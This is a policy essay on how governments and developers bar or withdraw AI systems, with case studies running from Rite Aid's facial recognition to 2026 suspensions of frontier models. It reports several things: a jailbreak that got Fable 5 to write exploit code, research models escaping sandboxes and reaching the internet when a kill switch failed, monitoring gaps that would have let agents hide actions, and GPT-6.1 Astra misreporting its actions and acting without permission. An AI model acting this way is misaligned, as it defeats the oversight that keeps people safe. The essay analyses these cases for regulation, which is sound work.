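If a government bars a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, the danger may return when someone publishes an equally capable open one. In 2026, open models took between two and seven months to match closed ones, by most measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, similar overall to a model OpenAI had released the previous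 December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and it grows every day until someone publishes a better open model.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. For hacking, which matters more to a regulator, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later placed GLM-5.3 near the upper end of AISI's 2026 range. These are laboratory results, and the simulated networks in AISI's tests had no active defenders.

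One government acting alone can therefore expect to delay a dangerous ability by months, not years. Even a short delay can be useful. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open model arrived about five months later. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting its decision as a success, and flaws still have to be repaired after they are found.

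The measured lag may understate how long a bar would delay rivals, because it was measured while rivals could study the leader's products. US officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. If they are right, barring a model before anyone outside the company can use it would also keep rivals from distilling it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that stronger defences against distillation, together with a shortage of chips, could widen the Chinese lag to nine months. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from early December, shows no sign yet of a wider lag in general ability.

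K3 shows how little one country can control. Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July, weeks after the US government had made Anthropic restrict its two newest models, and published the weights on 27 July. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, points out that demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within three days, and that publishing the weights let other companies run the model. The American order therefore probably did not cause the release. But K3 did not fully replace the restricted models. The British and American testers found it far behind the leading US models at attacking software.

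### Chips are easier to find than CFCs

The members of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on other countries by restricting trade with them. Governments could apply similar pressure by restricting sales of advanced chips, because few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, allegedly postponed its releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies.

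Shortages slow rivals but may not stop them. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, as saying China lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. A month later Moonshot released K3, which came close to the best American models in Moonshot's own tests.

Large training runs should also be easier to find than secret CFC production was. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose that an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. To finish the training in 90 days, xAI would need

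5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 160,000 chips.

An AI data center that draws about 225 megawatts uses roughly as much power as 190,000 American homes do on average. Its owner would struggle to hide it from satellites or the power company.

Efficient developers need much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. On the same assumptions, that would require only about 1,900 chips and 2.6 megawatts, as much power as a factory might use. K2.5 scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general ability, although GPT-5, which came out five months earlier, used perhaps 11 times as much computing power. Epoch calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If they are even roughly right, governments can monitor frontier training fairly well, but developers can soon train models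 with similar abilities in smaller data centres. The concentration of chips therefore strengthens the case for barring dangerous training runs at the frontier, but it does much less to help a regulator control a model once other people have its weights.

### One model with thousands of uses

American officials could consider asbestos pipe, brakes and roofing separately, but an order to withdraw an AI model ends all its uses together. The same model may draft letters, write software and help doctors, and also be able to attack computers. This weakens the case for barring a whole model because of one dangerous use. The owner of a hosted model can often block that use and leave the others running, which no asbestos manufacturer could do with its product. Such blocks sometimes fail, and they can hinder people defending computers against attacks, as they did at Hugging Face.

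A law like the American one on chemicals would be a poor fit for AI. The court that struck down the solvent ban in September 2026 required officials to judge each use separately, and a regulator would never finish doing that for a general-purpose model.

Regulating only particular applications of AI can make them less safe. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model in which one firm develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular market, such as summarising doctors' notes. Each firm decides how much to spend on safety and performance. If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the second firm alone, no higher than the firms would have reached anyway, the developer may cut its own safety spending by more than the second firm adds. The product then ends up less safe than it would have been without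 the rule. Well-chosen minimums for both firms avoided this problem and sometimes left both better off.

The model is theoretical and concerns safety standards, not bans. But developers might respond in the same way to a ban on a few applications, leaving the firms that use their AI models to deal with faults that only the developers can fix.

### Models that last for months

Governments gave owners of single-hull tankers 20 years or more to replace them, but AI developers replace models much faster. According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by the next April, an average of one new version every nine weeks. At that pace, a ten-year timetable would be pointless. Even the 240 days of reviews and public comment that Mark and Scher describe would have been too slow. If the US government had proposed a rule on the day OpenAI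 released GPT-5, three newer versions would have been released before the rule took effect.

Regulators should define a ban by the property that makes a model dangerous, such as a level of hacking ability. If they banned only a specific model, its owner could release a nearly identical successor.

Frequent replacement also means that users lose less when a model is withdrawn, because they can usually go back to a slightly weaker one. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, and GPT-5.4, seven weeks older, scored 156.1. The difference is about a quarter of the average gap between open and closed models, and the margins of error of the two scores overlap. Japan's electricity companies had no cheap replacement for their reactors and had to import fuel.

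A good substitute can change a regulator's decision. Take an invented AI system that brings $4 billion of benefits a year but may be dangerous, in which case it also does an average of $25 billion of harm a year. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, society can expect to gain 4 − 25p billion dollars a year by running it. With no substitute, barring it is better when

4 − 25p < 0,

which means when p is above 16%. Now suppose that users can go back to a safe older model that provides 90% of the benefits, or $3.6 billion a year. Barring the newer system is then better when

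4 − 25p < 3.6,

so the regulator should act once p is above 1.6%.

This reasoning fails if the older model has the same fault. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down a whole family of related models. An index of general ability can also fail to show a large loss in one skill, so an older model that drafts letters well may be of little use to someone looking for flaws in software.

In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) apply David Collingridge's dilemma to AI. Nobody can foresee a new technology's harms while it is easy to change, and by the time the harms are obvious, people depend on it so much that changing it is expensive. Asbestos is a good example. AI models are replaced quickly, which makes the dilemma less serious for any single model, but not for AI in general. A hospital that has organised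 its work around AI assistants may be able to exchange one for another, but would find it much harder to manage without any.

### What a phase-out would contain

AI developers already retire models for commercial reasons, and their practice shows that much of a phase-out is workable.

A regulator would start by publishing a finding that the owner could check and contest. The trigger might be a test result above a set limit, a serious incident, or the owner's failure to produce a safety case in time. The finding should state what the owner must do to have the bar lifted. If the danger were immediate, the regulator would suspend the system first, then publish the finding and let the owner contest it.

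Users then need notice. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months. OpenAI gave programmers three months to stop using GPT-4.5. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. These examples are somewhat encouraging for regulators, but in each case the company was replacing an old model with one it considered better. A regulator would more often withdraw a new model and leave users with an older one, so those users might need more time or help.

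The owner should keep an earlier model running as a fallback, once outside testers have checked it for the same fault. Hospitals and other essential services should choose and test a fallback before they need one. Anthropic's customers had little chance to prepare when it suspended Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the suspension raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services.

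A regulator could decide exemptions by adapting the essential-use test for CFCs. A hospital would have to show that it needed the model to protect patients and that no workable alternative existed, and its permission would expire after a fixed time. Defenders against cyberattack also have a plausible claim, because they found flaws with Mythos Preview. But Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own system did better in several tests. Some defenders might therefore fail the test because they have a workable alternative.

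Exemptions also require the owner to know who its users are. The US order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone in June because it could not check users' nationality in real time. An owner that had verified hospitals and security teams in advance could have kept serving them.

The regulator must also decide what happens to the weights. Deleting them removes the risk of theft but destroys evidence about the fault and prevents the owner from repairing the model later. Alternatively, the owner could keep the weights encrypted, with an independent body holding part of the key. Storage is evidently affordable, since Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Deletion makes more sense when a thief could do great harm with the model and researchers have finished studying it.

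Finally, the owner has to prove that it has complied. It cannot prove directly that no copy remains, but auditors can search its systems, inspect data-centre records and send test questions to its products to see whether they still use the barred model. An owner's word is not enough, because even an honest owner can overlook a model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

An invented timetable for a hosted model with a serious but not immediately catastrophic fault might look like this:

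| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator publishes its finding. The owner blocks the most dangerous functions, stops accepting new customers and tells users when the model will go. |
| 14 | The owner offers a fallback model that outside testers have checked. |
| 45 | The regulator decides which users may have exemptions. |
| 60 | The owner withdraws the model from everyone else. |
| 90 | Auditors report on whether any other copies are still running. |
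| 180 | The exemptions end unless their holders can justify them again, and the weights go into custody. |

None of this would work for a model with open weights, except where cloud companies run it for other people.

### Two mistakes a regulator can make

A regulator can err by barring a safe system or by allowing a dangerous one. If it bars a safe hosted system, it can correct the mistake by lifting the bar. In the invented example with a good fallback, six months of that mistake would cost society $200 million. But the regulator can never correct the mistake of letting a developer publish dangerous weights. This difference favours caution about publication even when the two mistakes are equally likely.

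But a mistaken bar is harder to notice than a mistaken approval, which an accident may reveal. If nobody runs a system, there is no evidence of how it would have behaved. Officials also know that the public will blame them for the victims of a system they approved, and that nobody can identify the patients a barred system would have saved, so they may leave a bar in place too long. Expiry dates and small supervised trials reduce this risk by making the regulator look at the evidence again. Developers will press for bars to be lifted, but their pressure may not exactly offset the officials' caution.

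Eguiluz and colleagues think that critics exaggerate how much strict rules hold back innovation. They point to aviation, where the chance of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 per departure in the United States and Canada in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years, while governments tightened safety rules. Better aircraft and navigation explain part of that drop, but the rules plainly did not stop the industry from growing. Aviation is weaker evidence about outright bars, since governments let airlines keep flying while they improved.

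### Driving users to something worse

A bar can also increase the total danger if users move to a less safe system. Let s be the share of users who switch and r the danger of the substitute relative to the barred system, per user. The bar reduces the danger only if

s × r < 1.

If regulators barred a closely monitored system, and half its users moved to an unmonitored one that was three times as dangerous per user while the other half stopped using such systems, the total danger would rise by half.

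Price is unlikely to keep users from switching. In AISI's tests, one simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. But how well a substitute works depends on the user. A business that lost access to Fable 5 could have done most of its ordinary work with K3, while an attacker would have lost more, because K3 was much worse at hacking. A regulator should estimate a ban's effect on attackers separately from its effect on everyone else. It could also require domestic cloud companies to apply the same safety rules to any substitute they host.

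Foreign developers may take some precautions of their own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and let only selected security partners use the model until then. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that two weeks was not enough.

Governments may also use safety as a pretext to protect domestic companies or punish a company they dislike. K3's release set off a debate in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) links that debate to Washington's concern about China's progress in AI. A ban could prevent some misuse, but it would remove cheap competitors of American companies. Howell suspects some AI developers tolerate regulation because it favours closed systems with few new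 entrants.

A model can be dangerous even when an official has mixed motives for restricting it, so critics still have to answer the evidence. They can do that only if the government publishes the evidence, which may be difficult when national security is cited. Using the same test for domestic and foreign models also makes a pretext easier to detect. AISI, for example, ran Chinese open models and American closed ones through the same simulated attacks.

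## Which AI systems have already been barred, suspended or withheld?

Governments have stopped several AI systems since 2023, mostly under consumer, traffic, privacy and trade laws that say little or nothing about AI. Developers have also withheld some of their own systems. None of the official orders described here rested on a finding that making the system safe would cost too much, but cost and technical limits affected how some of the orders ended.

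### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores. The software compared shoppers' faces with photographs of people whom the company suspected of theft or other misconduct, and alerted staff to any matches. Staff might then follow the shopper, search them or call the police. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. Staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle.

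Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms in a shop. In an invented example, 1,000 innocent people enter a store each day, the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them, and a shoplifter on the store's watchlist comes in once a month. The store would get about 30 false alerts a month and at most one true one. For half the alerts to be right, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 30,000. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested its software's accuracy, used blurry photographs, and trained its staff poorly.

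The FTC acted under its general power against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This is a kind of cost-benefit test, but the FTC did not have to work out what a safe system would have cost, because it could point to basic precautions that Rite Aid had skipped. It also accused the company of breaking a 2010 order on data security.

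Rite Aid settled but denied the allegations, saying it had tried the technology in only a small number of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. Afterwards it could use similar systems only if it tested and monitored them, and it would have to stop if it could not control the risks to shoppers, even if the reason was that the controls were too expensive. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, so the condition never had any practical effect.

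### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. State rules allowed immediate suspension if a company's vehicles were unsafe or the company had misrepresented safety information, and the DMV cited both grounds. Officials said Cruise had shown them video of the impact but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Cruise later hired lawyers to investigate, and they concluded that a bad internet connection might have interrupted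 the video and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what steps to take before applying to get its permits back, and said it would approve an application only when it was satisfied. Cruise corrected the fault within weeks by updating the software in all 950 cars. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate was below one per 10 million miles, but its driverless cars had covered only a few million.

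Correcting the software did not restore the regulator's trust in Cruise. The company's chief executive resigned, it dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in December 2024, when GM stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

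Among the official cases, Cruise comes closest to one in which an owner could not meet its safety cost. But GM itself decided to end Cruise's taxi business, partly over safety and partly because of the ordinary expense of building a taxi company. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, kept its California permits throughout. A regulator using the feasibility test could have taken that as evidence that the industry could run driverless taxis to the required standard even if Cruise could not.

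### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Earlier that month, a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante objected to the leak and also said that OpenAI had no valid legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. European privacy law allows a regulator to impose such a limit before it finishes investigating. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

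On 11 April, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, give them a way to correct or delete false statements about themselves, and check users' ages. OpenAI said it was technically impossible at the time to correct such statements, and offered to delete them instead. The Garante accepted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after four weeks. In December 2024, the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for the original violations. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

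The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's sudden suspension of ChatGPT to measure how a bar affects users. They compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time. Output may therefore have recovered more because people quickly evaded the order than because they had little need for ChatGPT.

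The Garante's second order, against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had a different result. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular, the regulator asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer "completely insufficient" and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

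DeepSeek could probably have afforded to answer the questions, but it disputed the regulator's authority. OpenAI, which had much more to lose in Europe, had cooperated within weeks. The order did not apply to copies of DeepSeek's open-weight model that Italians ran on their own computers or rented from other companies. But those copies sent no data to DeepSeek, so they did not undermine an order meant to protect personal data.

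Both orders came from a privacy regulator, and the European Commission has not yet used its separate powers over general-purpose models.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

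The US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the government's action as an escalation in US use of export controls on AI, and suggested that companies consider whether they need ways to check nationality.

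In its letter, the US government cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

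Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies. Anthropic did not object to governments having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law that was fair, transparent and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions.

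The comparison with weaker models is a good reason to think that this jailbreak was harmless. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because Fable 5 had abilities the other models lacked, and only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A small hole in the safeguards could have been a sign of larger ones, and the government might reasonably have wanted a few days to check. Anthropic did the published tests itself, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on its account of the evidence. Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported a wave of criticism within two days.

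The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. This resembled an essential-use exemption, although it favoured the model with fewer safeguards. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

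ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that, in return for access, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more access to models before release. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users therefore bore part of the burden of safety through lost capability. Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for joint research with the government.

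Anthropic said that government testers had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown on safety grounds. Fortune (2026) later reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a broader reason for the two weeks of talks, saying they had served to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. An owner facing such an order would not know which technical result would satisfy it.

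### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Owners can also stop their own systems without waiting for an order. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wanted stronger barriers between the models and its other computers, wider monitoring and more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It started the large run on 28 August.

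OpenAI began releasing the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, first to a limited number of organisations. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, and that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions. The company had decided it could sell a model with critical hacking ability if it blocked the most dangerous uses.

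The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. According to Fladgate, an automatic kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had repaired the flaws they found, and that none would have let agents escape both easily and without its monitors noticing.

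OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked, but did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the repairs. Under a licensing system, a regulator could have required that check before training resumed.

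On 28 September, OpenAI called off the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra update because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) adds that the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor did, started work without the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

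These faults were connected to what made the model useful, since it was better than earlier versions at long tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that gives up or asks for permission at every obstacle is safer but does less work, so repairing GPT-6.1 Astra would have made it less capable. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of that loss. It was able to wait because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. A company whose only product had failed the same tests would have been under much more pressure to release it.

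OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra but would train its underlying model further and use it to build later models in the GPT-6 series. Much of the withheld system may therefore reach the public under another name. That is a good outcome only if further training removes the faults rather than teaching the model to hide them. OpenAI said it would study the root causes of the faults, which is the only way to tell with any confidence whether they have been removed or hidden.

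By December 2026, OpenAI had been training frontier models again for two months and had not announced any change to its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside, with METR concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI announced the agreements shortly after California sued it. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The evaluators can publish what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue.

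### Anthropic's changed pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy promising to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

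Kaplan's argument has some force, because if one of several similar companies stops, the others will soon build an equally dangerous model, perhaps with fewer precautions. But a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will keep going when its rivals are closest, which is also when it is under the most pressure to neglect safety. Amodei himself wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, a company would seldom meet the condition for a pause.

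Anthropic did pause some work after dropping the promise. In the summer, it halted some testing and training after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that he was willing to extend the delay if the security work was not good enough by January.

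Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It acknowledges that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it was delaying the training by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But the disclosure does not show whether the extra time made the model safer, and Anthropic alone decides what counts as good enough.

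The old promise also depended on Anthropic's own judgement, and the company later rewrote it. Still, it gave outsiders a standard by which to criticise the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Amodei now says that voluntary measures are insufficient without a law.

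### Why some systems came back

The table separates the reason each system stopped from what happened to it later.

| System | Main reason it stopped | Who decided whether it could return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Harm to shoppers and neglected precautions | The FTC, through a fixed five-year term | Never returned; the company closed |
| Cruise's driverless taxis | An unsafe response to a crash and mistrust of the company | California's DMV | Never returned; GM stopped paying |
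| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy law | The Garante, through published conditions | Returned after four weeks |
| DeepSeek's service in Italy | Privacy law and refusal to cooperate | The Garante | App withdrawn; weights still available |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | The US government, through private talks | Returned within three weeks |
| OpenAI's frontier training | Escapes from testing and training environments | OpenAI | Resumed after two weeks in August and 11 days in September |
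| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions | OpenAI | Release cancelled; underlying model reused |
| Anthropic's next model | Precaution | Anthropic | Training delayed until at least January 2027 |

Two of the five official orders ended with the system back in use. In both cases a well-funded owner wanted to return and could make the required changes within weeks. Cruise also fixed its software quickly, but it could not repair its relations with the regulator as quickly. DeepSeek would not accept the regulator's authority, and Rite Aid could not have shortened its five-year ban by making improvements. These cases are too few and too well known to show reliably how often systems return to use, since owners who quietly abandon a system after a regulator's first letter rarely appear in the news.

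In the two cases where the system returned, the owner had also said that nobody could fully meet the highest standard at any price. OpenAI could not make ChatGPT correct false statements about people, so the Garante accepted deletion. Anthropic could not make Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks, and the US government lifted its order after the company blocked one technique in more than 99% of cases. Both authorities accepted incomplete safety, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator refused to restart Tsuruga 2 when its owner could not rule out an active fault. Accepting incomplete safety is defensible if the remaining harm is a false sentence about someone or help with a minor software flaw, but it would be much harder to defend if a jailbreak that still worked could let an attacker shut down a power grid.

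## What powers to bar an AI system exist or are proposed?

By December 2026, the European Union had the widest legal powers to bar AI systems as dangerous. American states mostly required frontier developers to disclose their safety work, and the federal government had only a voluntary testing scheme, though Congress and California were considering emergency powers. Most of those powers would apply only when a catastrophe was imminent or after a serious incident, so they would rarely stop an owner whose only failing was being unable to afford an adequate safeguard.

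### Forbidden uses and risky systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI. The original list has eight entries, including building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, and predicting from someone's personality profile alone that they will commit a crime. The bans have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

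An authority has to prove only that a system fits one of the definitions. Most of the definitions do not include harm, but some do. A manipulative system, for example, is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An owner cannot defend itself by showing that the alternatives cost too much. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours.

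These bans depend on a system's purpose, so they do not cover a system whose purpose is acceptable but whose owner cannot afford to make it safe. The act deals with such systems through a procedure borrowed from European product safety law. If a national authority has good reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the act. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the owner to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the owner fails to act, the authority can prohibit the system in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then have three months to object. If none objects, the other member states must restrict the system too.

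European product law defines a risky product as one whose danger exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose and foreseeable use. The owner's finances are not part of this definition. Because authorities must act proportionately, an owner can argue that a milder measure would be enough, but it cannot keep an unsafe system on the market by showing that it has no money. The owner normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, and can challenge the decision in a national court.

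The act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Even if such a system complies fully with the act, the authority can demand further measures if it still endangers people. An owner that could not pay for those measures would have to withdraw the system.

This power is limited because most of the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and other systems have few duties to breach. The procedure is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would probably not cover the hypothetical retailer's purchasing agent, which harms suppliers financially.

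### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. It may ask a developer to comply with the act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

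The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. For a withdrawal or recall, the act requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the act requires less evidence for the harsher measure. A court would probably reject that reading, because the principle of proportionality calls for stronger reasons for more severe measures.

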